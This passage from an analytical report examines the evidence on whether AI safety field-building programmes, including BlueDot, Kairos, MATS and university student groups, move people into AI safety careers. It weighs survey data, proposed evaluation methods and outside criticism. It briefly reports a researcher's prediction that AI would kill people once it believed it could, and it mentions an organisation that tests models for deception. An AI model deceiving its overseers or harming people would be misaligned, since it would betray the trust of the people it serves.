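| New roughly full-time work on AI safety | 342 people offered places in 2022 | 31% | About two years |
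| "High-impact jobs" | Over 5,000 people trained by 2025 | About 20% | Any time since 2022 |
| Full-time work in AI safety | Over 7,000 people reached | About 14% | Any time |
| "Impactful roles" | Graduates, number not given | 25% | Six months |

This table should not be read as a trend. The share could have fallen because BlueDot now teaches more people who are only curious, or because many participants took a course too recently to have changed jobs. BlueDot's own counts of the people it has taught also differ. Early in 2024, BlueDot Impact wrote that over 2,000 people had graduated from its AI safety courses since 2022, while the timeline on its *About us* page gives 400 participants for 2022 and 900 people trained in 2023.

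The effect of the course itself is also harder to isolate than it was in 2022, because BlueDot now also runs in-person programmes and has awarded $12.6 million in grants. These include career transition grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for people who want to leave their jobs. BlueDot has helped someone who takes the course, receives a grant and then works on AI safety full-time, but a student group that copies only the course should not expect the same result.

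### Kairos's count of about 80

Kairos reported in 2026 that around 80 people had moved into full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after taking part in its programmes. An AI agent searched for everyone in the programmes' records, and staff then manually checked each person it found. They counted only jobs at organisations they considered committed to AI safety or policy, which they describe as a relatively high bar. Kairos calls the result conservative.

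That is probably a fair count of people. An automated search will miss some who have changed their names or keep no public profile, and the manual check removes most of the false matches. Kairos also claims a large part of the credit for these careers, but its evidence for that is weaker. It points out that its programmes reach people early, that many of the 80 had been through no other AI safety programme, and that it surveys participants before and after. It doesn't publish the survey results or say how many of the 80 had been through no other programme.

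If a participant went through no other programme, that doesn't show that Kairos made the difference. A determined student might read the same papers alone and email a researcher. Without Kairos, someone else might also have run SPAR, which Kairos took over from its previous organisers and which supplies a large share of Kairos's participants.

The count is even less useful to a student organiser, because Kairos combines all its programmes. A student who only attends an intro fellowship is in neither SPAR nor Pathfinder, so could not be among the 80. If most of the 80 came through SPAR, the figure would mainly reflect research mentoring, whereas if most came through Pathfinder, it would support the view that organisers gain the most from student groups. Kairos doesn't report how many of the 80 came through each programme, or how many participants there were in total.

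A rate would still depend partly on whom a programme selects. MATS's 80% is more than twice BlueDot's 36%, but MATS chooses people who are close to ready for a job. As Thomas-Walters notes, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that committed may well have found another way into the field. Żurek argues that a programme with less committed participants will probably see fewer of them stay in the field, but has more room to change what they do. An introductory course could therefore place a much smaller share of its participants than MATS and still have a larger effect on each one.

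### Comparing the people who got in with those who did not

Thomas-Walters audited 17 AI safety talent programmes, including BlueDot, Kairos as a whole and Pathfinder. None had published a study with a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomised trial, and none had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome. The audit did not cover individual campus groups, but no published study of an introductory AI safety course, on campus or online, appears to have used a comparison group or random admission.

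Some of this work may exist privately. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never shared them, and that it had probably done the same for other large grantees. Students choosing a course and organisers deciding whether to copy one can't use unshared evaluations.

The easiest improvement would be to look up rejected applicants too. BlueDot turned down 108 people in 2022 and presumably had their application forms. The staff had just searched for 342 people and could have searched for these 108 the same way. One commenter on the audit suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to fill in a survey, which would have cost $5,400 for all 108.

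If 30% of the rejected applicants had also been working in AI safety by 2024, BlueDot's 36% would look much less impressive. If only 5% had been, there would be stronger evidence that the course made a difference, though it would not be conclusive, because BlueDot tried to choose the better applicants. With groups of 342 and 108, an analyst could reliably detect a difference of about 14 percentage points. That is enough to test whether the course caused most of the rise, but not whether it redirected only the 20.

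A better comparison, which economists call regression discontinuity, uses only the people near the cut-off. Suppose staff score applicants out of 100 and admit everyone with 70 or more. Someone with 71 is probably much like someone with 69, and a different scorer might have swapped their scores. The analyst fits one line to the later career outcomes of people below 70 and another to those of people at or above it, then measures the jump between the lines at 70. If nothing else changes at that score, the jump is the effect of getting in.

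*Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2025) applies the method to admissions at all 35 public universities in Texas, using cut-offs in entrance test scores. Students who barely got in were 12 percentage points more likely to ever complete a bachelor's degree than those who barely missed, and eventually had 8% higher earnings. Comparing all admitted students with all rejected ones would have mixed the effect of university with the effect of having better scores.

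The method suits AI safety programmes because their selection is uncertain near the cut-off. When MATS (2026) analysed its own admissions, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. These figures cover only people MATS admitted, so they probably understate how well applications separate strong candidates from weak ones across the whole pool. But they do support the narrower claim that two applicants with nearly equal scores are hard to rank.

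For an introductory course, the main obstacle is sample size. Thomas-Walters expects that most research fellowships, with a few dozen places each, would have to pool their data. BlueDot has far more participants, but when it accepts three quarters of applicants, few people fall just below the admissions cutoff, and a campus group that takes everyone has no cutoff. Programmes would also need either fresh consent from past applicants or a documented legal justification for using their data in this way. A consent box on future application forms would solve most of that problem. Kairos is building Talent Commons, a shared database of participants and applicants that could hold the records. However, people can opt out, and those who have left the field may be the most likely to do so.

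### Deciding what to measure beforehand

An organisation that studies its own past data can try several definitions of success and publish the result that looks best, or publish nothing if they all look bad. The commenter who suggested the survey payments, who works in global health, distrusted retrospective studies for this reason. The remedy is to write down the outcome, the date of measurement and the method before anyone looks at the data, and preferably to have an outsider do the analysis.

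Thomas-Walters proposes counting people who work full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the admission decision, because researchers can find this out without a survey. For introductory courses, it would be worth checking at six months, eighteen months and three years to learn whether the course redirects people into the field or only speeds up their entry. If it redirects them, the gap between admitted and rejected applicants should last. If it only speeds them up, the gap should open early and then close as the rejected applicants find their own way in. BlueDot had to guess at this distinction when it divided its 105 entrants into 20 and 85.

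Outside evaluators already do similar work for other programmes. In Britain, the government's Employment Data Lab has analysed the Aspiring Professionals Programme, which supports students from poorer backgrounds from school to their first graduate job. The Lab gives programme providers group-level information on employment and benefits. Such records can show whether someone has a job, but probably not whether the job is in AI safety, so an evaluator of these courses would still need a list of organisations and roles that count as AI safety.

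### Admission by lottery

Random admission would give the clearest answer. A course could admit its strongest applicants as usual, reject those who clearly don't fit, and draw lots among the rest. The winners and losers would be alike on average in ambition, ability, and everything the application form didn't cover. They would also see the same news and face the same job market.

How many people a trial needs depends on the size of the effect. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, the number in each group is approximately:

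**n = 7.84 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²**

Here p₀ is the share who would be working in the field without the course, and p₁ is the share with it.

| Without the course | With the course | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | about 23 |
| 30% | 36% | about 960 |
| 10% | 12% | about 3,830 |
| 2% | 4% | about 1,140 |

Under the first row's assumption, the course caused BlueDot's whole rise from 5% to 36%, and a trial the size of a few cohorts could confirm an effect that large. Under the second row's, the course redirected only the 20. The remaining rows illustrate smaller effects. A campus group with 60 participants a year could not detect any of the smaller effects on its own, so a useful trial would need a large central provider or many groups working together.

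Kidd objected to randomising admission to MATS. He argued that there may be only a few years before AGI, that every cohort matters, and that choosing slightly worse fellows for the best mentors could do serious harm. Another commenter, who favoured a trial, agreed that it could be unfair to the best applicants. These objections are weaker for an introductory course. A lottery among mid-ranked applicants would still admit the strongest applicants, and those who lost could still read the free course materials.

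Applicants who lose a lottery for places could also join later. BlueDot now starts courses every month, so it could draw lots to decide who begins straight away and who waits six months. That would test any claim about what happens within six months of a course without denying anyone a place. It would not reveal much about careers after three years, because both groups would have taken the course by then.

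Some applicants who lose the lottery would take a similar course elsewhere or start a reading group with friends, which would shrink the difference between the groups. This is acceptable for a funder, because some applicants would do the same if the course closed. A more serious limit is that a lottery among mid-ranked applicants measures the course's effect only on them. If a course does most of its good through one or two exceptional people it would always have admitted, the trial could show no effect even if the course was worth its cost.

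A trial would also follow only the applicants, so a job would count as a gain even if the alumnus took the place of an equally good candidate. To find out how often that happens, someone would have to ask employers who their second choice was and how much worse they expected that person to be. Thomas-Walters found no programme among the 17 that had published anything on this.

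## Asking people in the field what brought them there

BlueDot and Kairos looked at which of their participants later entered the field. Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, instead surveyed people who were already doing work it valued, or seemed likely to, and asked what had led them there. It ran the survey in 2020 and 2023. In 2023, respondents named university groups more often than any other influence, and supporters of the groups often cite this result.

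### Who answered

Open Philanthropy limited its 2020 survey to invited people who worked on, or were interested in, what it called longtermist priority work, which mostly meant risks from advanced AI, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism movement. According to Open Philanthropy, its staff asked well-connected advisers in these fields to recommend people whose careers looked especially valuable and had mostly begun to look that way since mid-2017. As a rough test, the adviser should have been willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person in the field. Open Philanthropy offered $200 for completing the questionnaire, which probably took about three hours, and 217 of the 242 people invited did so.

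Because so few people declined, the advisers' recommendations affected the sample much more than refusals did. Some advisers worked at organisations that the questionnaire asked about, and someone whom no adviser knew had little chance of an invitation. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports that 61% of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, and that respondents were much more involved in effective altruism than people who answered a general survey of the movement.

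Less is public about the 2023 survey. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal's post setting out the multiplier argument, gives results for 329 people. They included employees of AI companies, staff at technical, policy and field-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers. The funder was interested in global catastrophic risks, so some respondents may work on pandemics or other dangers, and some had not yet started a job in these areas. The 25% who named a university group are therefore a share of all these respondents, not just of those who work in AI safety.

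### The four most important influences

In both 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy asked people to name their most important influences without giving them a list to choose from. In 2020, it first asked them to brainstorm about their teenage years, their adult life and the people who had mattered to them, and to look beyond effective altruism. It then asked them to pick the four factors that had most increased their expected positive impact on the world, compared with siblings or classmates who had a similar start in life. In 2023, it asked respondents about the four most important influences on their current career path.

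This is a demanding test for a student club, because people may instead credit their parents, partner or personality. Answers in 2023 included "my partner" and "inherent curiosity". The table shows some of the more common influences and a few less common ones that are relevant to this report.

| Influence | People who named it, of 329 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
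| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| The writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk | 37 | 11% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| The online AGISF course | 5 | 2% |

Overall, 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was then funding. The team had evidently paid for things that people in the field value. The figure is weaker evidence that its funding brought people into the field, because some of these programmes would have found other funding or run on volunteers. Also, if a funder supports a large part of a field's programmes, most people in the field will have encountered its grantees.

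The 2020 percentages are much smaller only because the funder calculated them differently. In 2020 it divided the mentions of each factor by all 867 answers, while in 2023 it divided them by the number of people. If everyone gives four answers, a factor that a quarter of people name makes up about 6% of the answers. The rankings are easier to compare. Local effective altruism groups, including student groups, came first or tied with 80,000 Hours on the unprompted questions in 2020, so they ranked high in both years.

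### Comparing groups with the online course

Sixteen times as many people named a university group as named the online AGISF course. This difference does not show that the groups were more effective.

A low count in 2023 is poor evidence that a young programme doesn't work. The course's first open round began in the summer of 2021, and the 2023 answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022. Rose estimated from the earlier survey that people often took two to four years from first hearing about effective altruism to becoming involved enough for an adviser to recommend them, so many of the course's early participants would not yet have reached that point. MATS was also new, and only six people named it. Yet Marius Hobbhahn told Bergal that without MATS there would be no Apollo Research, the organisation he founded to test AI models for deceptive behaviour.

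University groups had probably also reached far more people than the online course, which had offered places to only about 520 by the end of 2022. The groups would have needed roughly 8,500 participants to have the same number of mentions per participant as the course. Effective altruism clubs, some of them many years old, existed at dozens of universities and could easily have had that many, though nobody has published a count.

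Bergal's table also puts all university groups in one row, without separating AI safety groups from effective altruism clubs. At the time, most campus AI safety activity took place inside those clubs, so many of the 82 people may have joined a club that introduced them to several causes. Their answers are weak evidence of how well a stand-alone AI safety group founded in 2025 would do.

Finally, many groups taught AGISF's reading list themselves. Someone who took the course at Harvard would probably name the Harvard group rather than the curriculum, so the survey can't separate the effect of the readings from the effect of the group.

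### The people who did not enter

The 25% is the share of respondents who credit a group. A student deciding whether to join, or a funder deciding whether to pay, would want to know the reverse, which is how many group members enter the field. Getting from one to the other takes two more numbers:

**share of members who enter = (share of entrants who were members × number of entrants) ÷ number of members**

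Suppose there are 4,000 students of similar ability and interests, and 400 of them enter the field. The table gives three invented cases. In each one, 100 of the 400 entrants belonged to a group, so a survey of entrants would find that 25% had been members.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who entered | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Non-members who entered | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Members who did not enter | 300 | 900 | 1,900 |
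| Non-members who did not enter | 3,300 | 2,700 | 1,700 |
| **Share of members who entered** | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| **Share of non-members who entered** | 8% | 10% | 15% |

In case A, members were three times as likely as non-members to enter the field. In case B membership made no difference, and in case C members were only a third as likely to enter. The funder surveyed people who had entered the field, and the top two rows, which count such people, are the same in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, it would need to know how common membership was among similar people who did not enter. Even in case A, membership might not have caused the difference, because the most committed students might have been the ones who joined.

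The actual survey asked respondents for their four main influences, which is a stricter test than membership. In 2020, 155 of the 217 respondents had had some contact with a local group, but many of them did not list it as an influence. The 82 people who did were making a judgement about cause, and it would be strange if all of them were wrong. But each was judging only their own career. In the earlier worked example, a course broke even if it produced one extra entrant for every 150 students. By that standard, 82 extra entrants would justify groups with about 12,300 participants. If the groups were decisive for only a quarter of the 82, they would justify about 3,000. The survey reached only part of the field, so the true number of people who credit a group is higher, but there is no figure for how many people took part in the groups.

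Nearly all active members of Georgia Tech's AI safety group took its intro fellowship, but most people who take the fellowship never become active. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* calls this "high recall and low precision". A survey of only the active members would make the fellowship look much more effective than it is, because it would leave out the participants who never became active.

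Rose notes that about 7% of respondents to the 2020 survey had been undergraduates at MIT, which had around 4,500 undergraduates. Oxford and Cambridge each accounted for 8%, and each had around 12,000 undergraduates. By this rough comparison, an MIT undergraduate was about twice as likely to end up in the survey as one at Oxford or Cambridge. The rates for Harvard and Stanford were similar to those for Oxford and Cambridge.

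The credit given to groups followed a very different pattern. Respondents rated how much each influence had helped them, and the funder gave one point for a slight help, three for a help, ten for a big help, and negative points for hindrances. Rose found that groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard earned 44% of the points for all 66 groups mentioned, and the vast majority of the points for groups at top-15 universities. So MIT's group got little of the credit, although MIT produced respondents at a high rate.

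Rose suggests that a group at MIT might have been able to do much more. An equally good explanation is that MIT students were entering the field without one. The data can't show which explanation is right, since 7% of 217 is only about 15 people and MIT attracts unusually technical students. Some groups were also much older than others, so they had more time to influence people. Comparisons like this would still make the surveys more useful. A funder could count entrants per thousand students at many universities, before and after each one got a group.

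Surveys of entrants also miss people whom a group put off. Rose describes the 2020 results as "primarily data about success stories" and points out that anyone driven away entirely would not have been among the respondents.

### The influence of the question and the asker

Bergal gives two reasons the 2023 figures may be skewed. Her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through field-building organisations, and respondents who knew the funder was asking may have had its programmes in mind. She says the team tries to correct for some of this when it uses the data, but she gives no corrected figures.

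The 2020 survey shows how much prompting can matter. After the open question, respondents saw a list of 34 organisations, pieces of writing and meeting places. They rated each one and chose the three that had helped them most. Local effective altruism groups ranked first, or tied for first, on the open question, but fourth on one of the list measures and seventh on the other. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second when it was on the list, but thirteenth or fifteenth on the open question. It could also see who had given which answer, which may have influenced respondents who hoped for a grant.

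Some people gave inconsistent answers within one questionnaire. Open Philanthropy examined 50 replies in detail and found that about 20% of these people had named an item from the list as a top factor in their lives, but later left it out of their top three and chose another item they had not named before. The unprompted question is probably more trustworthy, because people asked whether an organisation helped them can easily answer whether they like it instead. But a list can also remind people of something important they had forgotten. Groups did better without a list, so prompting by name can't explain their first place in 2023. Knowing that the funder cares about such programmes could still have primed people to name groups.

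Recruiting respondents through particular organisations can also distort the results. The research organisation Rethink Priorities measured this effect in its EA Survey, a shorter and much larger survey of the effective altruism movement. In 2024, 18.5% of respondents reached the survey through 80,000 Hours. When the analysts left these people out, the share who had first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours fell from 15.8% to 11.5%, and the share who called 80,000 Hours important for getting involved fell from 59.2% to 53.2%. The bias in Bergal's figures could be larger or smaller, but adjustments of this size would leave university groups among the most common influences.

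The survey's age is a bigger limitation. Bergal warns against treating the 2023 results as current evidence of what has the largest effect. She thinks that far more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, and that people now more commonly encounter AI safety directly. The respondents' university groups also predate Kairos, Pathfinder and most of the independent AI safety groups. Bergal believes that groups still have a large effect, but in March 2026 her figures still came from the 2023 survey.

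### How influences followed one another

A list of four influences does not show their order. Bergal could not share the written answers from the survey, so for her 2026 post she asked nine people whose work she considers valuable how they came to do it. She says she "to some extent cherry-picked" them. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, summarised most of their stories, and Bergal added, in their own words, what they had said about the most important influences.

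Adam Kaufman had long thought superintelligence would be dangerous, but assumed nobody would build it in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined the AI safety group's AGISF reading group, where he made most of his close friends. As language models improved, he came to see the problem as urgent. At a retreat held by the Harvard and MIT groups, he met Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research organisation Redwood Research. Kaufman then did MATS at Redwood, took time off university and stayed. He thinks he probably owes his current job to a conversation with Shlegeris in a hot tub, and that the Harvard group was "probably fairly counterfactual" for him.

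Gabriel Wu arrived at Harvard before it had a formal AI safety group. Someone gave him *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival, and he joined seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss such threats. He went to a long workshop in California, then an interpretability bootcamp, and then applied for an internship at Redwood. He later led the Harvard group and now works on alignment at OpenAI. Wu gives much of the credit to students in the group who noticed him and "made sure to bump me to apply to things". Their encouragement wasn't part of a designed programme, and a count of course participants would not capture it.

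Catherine Brewer describes a smaller effect. Brewer had found 80,000 Hours before university, joined the effective altruism group at Oxford, and argued about AI safety with friends there. Someone in the group recommended a summer research fellowship, which led to another in AI governance and then to a job at Open Philanthropy. Brewer guesses that the people at Oxford sped things up by about six months, but also that this led to the first fellowship. A survey in which people list only their four most important influences would not distinguish this kind of acceleration from a complete change of career.

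Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, completed the first AGISF course. When Bergal asked what had mattered most, he listed seven influences, starting with his university effective altruism group, and the course was not among them. The course may have done little for him, or it may have been a useful step that he no longer thinks about. His answer shows that a survey can miss an introductory course even when it was part of someone's route into the field.

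These stories make a causal effect more believable than percentages alone, because they describe how the effect happened. Kaufman needed friends who took the problem seriously, a meeting with someone who could hire him, and a programme that let him prove himself. But if every step was necessary, his job could be counted three times, as a success for the Harvard group, the retreat and MATS. A new group that copies only Harvard's reading group may also get much worse results, because Harvard's members had unusually good access to professionals. Three of Bergal's nine people came through Harvard's AI safety community, so the stories describe one exceptional campus better than the average one.

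### Other surveys

The EA Survey shows how much the answer depends on the wording. The 2024 survey included several differently worded questions about groups, each with a list of options. Its respondents are effective altruists with varied interests, and its category for groups includes city groups as well as university ones.

| Survey | Question | Answers allowed | Share who named groups |
|---|---|---|---|
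| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | Most important influences on your career path | Four, without a list | 25% |
| EA Survey, 2024 | Where you first heard of effective altruism | One | About 8% |
| EA Survey, 2024 | What was important for getting you involved in it | Any number | 31% |
| EA Survey, 2024 | What most helped you to have an impact in the past 12 months | Any number | 18% |

The 31% is therefore not a sign that groups have become more important since 2023, because people could tick as many boxes as they liked and joining a movement is easier than changing career. Comparing the 31% with the 8% is more informative, since both figures come from the same survey. Groups seem to matter more for drawing people into effective altruism than for telling them it exists. The same could be true of AI safety groups, especially now that students hear about AI risk in the news, but the EA Survey didn't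 ask about them.

Alumni surveys ask what a programme changed, which comes closer to measuring its counterfactual effect. In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, alumni described particular outcomes and ticked options such as "Sped up outcome by >6 months" and "Possibly no version of this would have happened otherwise". One of them, who had organised two conferences, ticked that the conferences probably would not have happened without MATS, that MATS had sped them up by less than six months, and that it had sped them up by more than six months. Even people who try to answer carefully find it hard to imagine their lives without a programme. The survey also covers only people who got into MATS, so it can't show how many of them needed a student group or an introductory course to get in.

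Employers give a much more favourable picture of the online courses. For 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, 38 people who run organisations working on AI safety suggested ways for job hunters to improve their skills, and BlueDot's courses came first among the programmes that several people mentioned. This is compatible with the 2% for AGISF in 2023, because employers were recommending a next step for beginners rather than describing how their own staff had entered the field. BlueDot had also grown a great deal since the early courses, and a free course that accepts many people is easy to recommend.

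The older interviews in *How to become an AI safety researcher* describe a smaller and more closely connected field. All the researchers interviewed knew at least something about effective altruism or the rationalist community, an overlapping movement concerned with clear thinking. Three said that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was particularly important in their decision to work on AI safety, and three said the same of 80,000 Hours' writing. The summary of those answers is about influential reading, so it doesn't show whether books mattered more to these researchers than the people they knew.

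## What journalists, scholars and critics have observed

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who run the groups, fund them or credit them for their own careers. Outside observers have published much less, and they ask different questions, mostly about who funds the groups, what students come to believe and what students give up.

### Stanford in 2023

The most detailed press account is a July 2023 Washington Post report, which the Anchorage Daily News also published as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). The reporter drew on interviews with Gabriel Mukobi, a student organiser, and Paul Edwards, a professor, and on Mukobi's emails and published plan for Stanford's AI safety group.

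Mukobi was concerned about animal welfare when he first heard the claim that AI could wipe out humanity, and he found it hard to believe. He then joined Stanford's effective altruism club, and by 2022 progress in AI had made the warnings seem more plausible. In his plan, he proposed to recruit a broad group of students and "funnel" the most promising ones towards the field. Because some people considered the field disreputable, the group would "prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". By the time of the report, 100 students had completed its discussion courses.

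The reporter concluded that wealthy donors were recruiting elite students to put rogue AI ahead of other threats. The evidence supports part of this, since donors did pay organisers and Mukobi did plan to select students. But the reporter quoted nobody who only took the course, so the report can't show whether the course changed anyone's priorities. Edwards had also found that some students already worried more about superhuman AI than about surveillance or autonomous weapons before Stanford's AI safety group existed. He found this after he began helping to develop a class on human extinction in 2018.

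### The study of AI safety's "epistemic culture"

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) treat AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that the community's recruiting and research reinforce each other, and that anyone judging its claims about AI should understand this.

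The paper opens with a hypothetical undergraduate who joins a student organisation, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and ends up building language models at a technology company. The researchers say the story is close to a real path. Campus groups are not one of the four things they analysed, so the study is better evidence about the field students enter than about what happens in a weekly meeting.

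Shazeda Ahmed, the lead author, gives more background in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink. The team began in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making body of the crypto billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. Ahmed found most of the people she interviewed "very earnest". Many did not call themselves effective altruists, and they seemed to want most of all a community where they could discuss these ideas without stigma. Ahmed has no reason to flatter the organisers, and her account fits what they say about friendship.

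Ahmed also says that her team's work partly inspired the Washington Post's reporting, and the Post quotes her, so the two accounts shouldn't be treated as independently confirming each other. The study appeared in a special issue, and *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a Tech Policy Press interview with some of the contributors, makes the issue's critical aims clear. Those aims probably affected which observations seemed worth pursuing, though they don't make the observations wrong.

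### Students in the news, 2025 and 2026

More recent coverage has focused on people who change their lives because of AI. Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* summarises a 2025 Forbes report about Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left because she feared she "might not be alive to graduate". She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety and does not plan to go back. A former member of Harvard's AI safety club told Forbes that he sympathised, but nothing in the account connects Blair's decision to a student group.

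A reporter for Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) attended a picnic of about two dozen people, which an organiser had deliberately held between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. One attendee, Matthew Khoriaty, had turned down a software job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 a year for an AI safety fellowship at a third of the pay. Another was reconsidering a PhD. Everyone the reporter spoke to felt a similar urgency, as would be expected of people who chose to spend a Sunday afternoon discussing how to slow AI down. But they disagreed about what to do. One researcher called safety an engineering problem, while a protest organiser wanted advanced AI development to stop completely.

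Student newspapers have written little about AI safety groups. The Daily Northwestern's *Northwestern’s Responsible AI Student Organization draws attention to ethical dilemmas, practical concerns* (2025) covers a different kind of club, founded in 2020 to discuss AI ethics. Its members hold weekly conversations, build small models, publish a newsletter and discuss problems such as hiring software that passes over women. The club's president, one of two freshmen at her first meeting, remembers it as so welcoming that it "made my month". An AI safety organiser could have told the same story, so warmth towards newcomers is not by itself a sign of manipulation.

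### Whether donors decide what seems important

Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, told the Post that "the conversation is just hijacked". She and other critics think that fear of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as racist decisions about mortgages. Donors could have the same effect on campus without telling anyone what to think. If one cause offers free books, trips and paid organising jobs (up to $80,000 a year for an undergraduate leader in 2023), students may judge its importance by its prominence.

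Some of the best evidence for this criticism comes from people who are grateful for the money. Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* includes the career story of Aric Floyd, who now presents videos about AI. At a 2022 workshop on AI risk, he found the resources spent on each person "kind of absurd". He took the spending as a costly signal that it was worth it for him in particular to think about the subject, and he left "pretty bought in". Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of Apollo Research, says a personal grant removed his financial excuses and motivated him because someone had bet money on him. The money made both men readier to act on the case for AI risk without making that case any stronger. Bergal counts these stories as successes, but a critic could cite them as examples of the problem.

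Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, told the Post that racist algorithms and rogue AI both arise because AI systems do not behave as their programmers intended. That is true of some cases, but a company that trains a hiring tool on its own past decisions may get exactly the behaviour it intended, and the result can still be unjust.

His better reply was that these risks had received too little attention partly because people considered them speculative, as they had once considered pandemics. Donors who fund neglected work will always look as if they are pushing an eccentric concern, even when they are right. Open Philanthropy's money also did not produce agreement at Stanford, where it funded an existential risk initiative that Edwards launched with the epidemiologist Steve Luby. Luby seems to have found the arguments persuasive. Edwards thought there should be room to study the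 question, but he told a national newspaper that an AI takeover was "not happening" because there were too many humans in the loop.

The argument from neglect has weakened, as Ahmed pointed out on the podcast. Evan Hubinger, who led one of the first two AGISF cohorts, gave a talk in 2022 predicting that AI would kill people once it believed it could, and few noticed. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%, in a post that got tens of millions of views, according to Reporter.gr's *Πόσο ρεαλιστικές είναι οι προβλέψεις για αφανισμό της ανθρωπότητας σε 10 χρόνια;*, which summarises another Washington Post article. A first-year student who worries about AI today could have first heard about the risk almost anywhere. Donors therefore have less influence over whether students hear about it, but they still have a lot over which responses students see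 as a career.

### Recruiting and open inquiry

An organiser who wants students to enter the field has a reason to hide weaknesses in the argument that a teacher should point out. Mukobi's line about "unaligned" professors shows this conflict most clearly. A sceptical AI professor could damage a new group's reputation, but would also be the person on campus best able to tell its members where they were wrong.

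Edwards had a similar complaint about the wider field. He noticed that writers on its forums revise their posts in response to comments, which works a little like peer review but leaves out outside experts. He called this an "alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out". Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says more mildly that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that Ahmed and colleagues also found a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and proposes that researchers publish enough for outsiders to check their claims.

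Supporters of the groups have also worried that people may accept conclusions without understanding the arguments. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that this can happen when people in a reading group skim the texts, and that some may believe the conclusions even though they notice they are confused. One-sided reading lists make this more likely.

The best reply is that a group which recruits this way defeats its own purpose. Someone who has misunderstood the problem will probably work on useless solutions, and someone who can't answer basic objections will embarrass the field in front of machine learning researchers. An organiser who cares about results should therefore want students who can argue back. This argument is convincing for researchers but less so for other jobs, and the same post acknowledges that people may be able to do useful work even if they can't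 explain for themselves why AI safety matters.

The reply also assumes that organisers are rewarded for the right thing. Most of the evaluations described earlier measure how many people enter the field, so a student who studies the arguments carefully and decides the risk is small counts the same as one who stops coming after the first week. A group committed to open inquiry would regard the first student as a success and could report how many participants finished the course less worried than they began.

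A commenter under Bergal's post drew a related distinction between good field-building, which puts people where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately, and bad field-building, which mostly sends them to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining power for themselves. The commenter admitted this was a rough guide, but a student group could apply it to the jobs it celebrates.

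The harms Bergal warns of fit what outsiders observed. A hurried facilitator might misrepresent key ideas, and a group that avoids professors may alienate people who would otherwise have been sympathetic. Recruiters can also empower the wrong people, and she mentions Bankman-Fried among the substantial negatives. Her examples are all harms to the cause or the world, but a student who leaves university for a career that never starts is also harmed, even if the field loses nothing.

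### Pressure to change career

Another commenter asked Bergal why someone with ten years of experience feeding the homeless or working in public health should work on AI safety. The commenter had met dozens of people who seemed pressured to do so "regardless of skillset, experience, background or interest".

A third commenter replied that AI safety also needs policy researchers, recruiters, managers and operations staff, and agreed that some people should stay where they are. But the commenter argued that capable people often rule themselves out because they feel like impostors, so any message about who is suited to the field will mislead somebody. Kairos has tried to word its decision emails so that people whose strengths may lie elsewhere consider other options, without discouraging those who would take a rejection too hard. The commenter knew two doctors from public health who now do exceptional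 work on AI risk. "We're in an emergency," the commenter wrote, adding that many people, though not everyone, should drop what they are doing.

This deals fairly well with the question of skills. It deals less with what the doctors' former patients or programmes lost, and two people's success cannot show how such moves typically turn out. It also leaves the complaint about pressure mostly unanswered, because telling people there is an emergency also pressures them. Telling them is honest if the emergency is real, but they should also hear how uncertain the forecasts are.

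The argument about wasted skills is weaker for students, who have less experience to throw away than a public health worker, but they may find it harder to resist a group of friends who agree. There is little direct evidence of how much groups pressure students. Where organisers have measured career intentions, as in British Columbia, a term of discussion barely changed them. A few students do make drastic choices. According to the introduction to a later podcast, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed thinks the community is "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency". On *Overthink*, she wondered what people who expected either disaster or utopia within three to five years would say once the time had passed. If the forecast was wrong, someone who gave up a degree would have lost a good deal more than someone who kept their job.

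### Too few junior posts

Encouragement is also harder to justify when jobs are scarce. By the estimates given earlier, about as many people will train as AI safety fellows in 2026 as already work full-time in the field. The field would have to roughly double within a year to employ them all. The gap is smaller than this suggests because some fellows will do two programmes or return to a degree, but all of them are already past the introductory stage.

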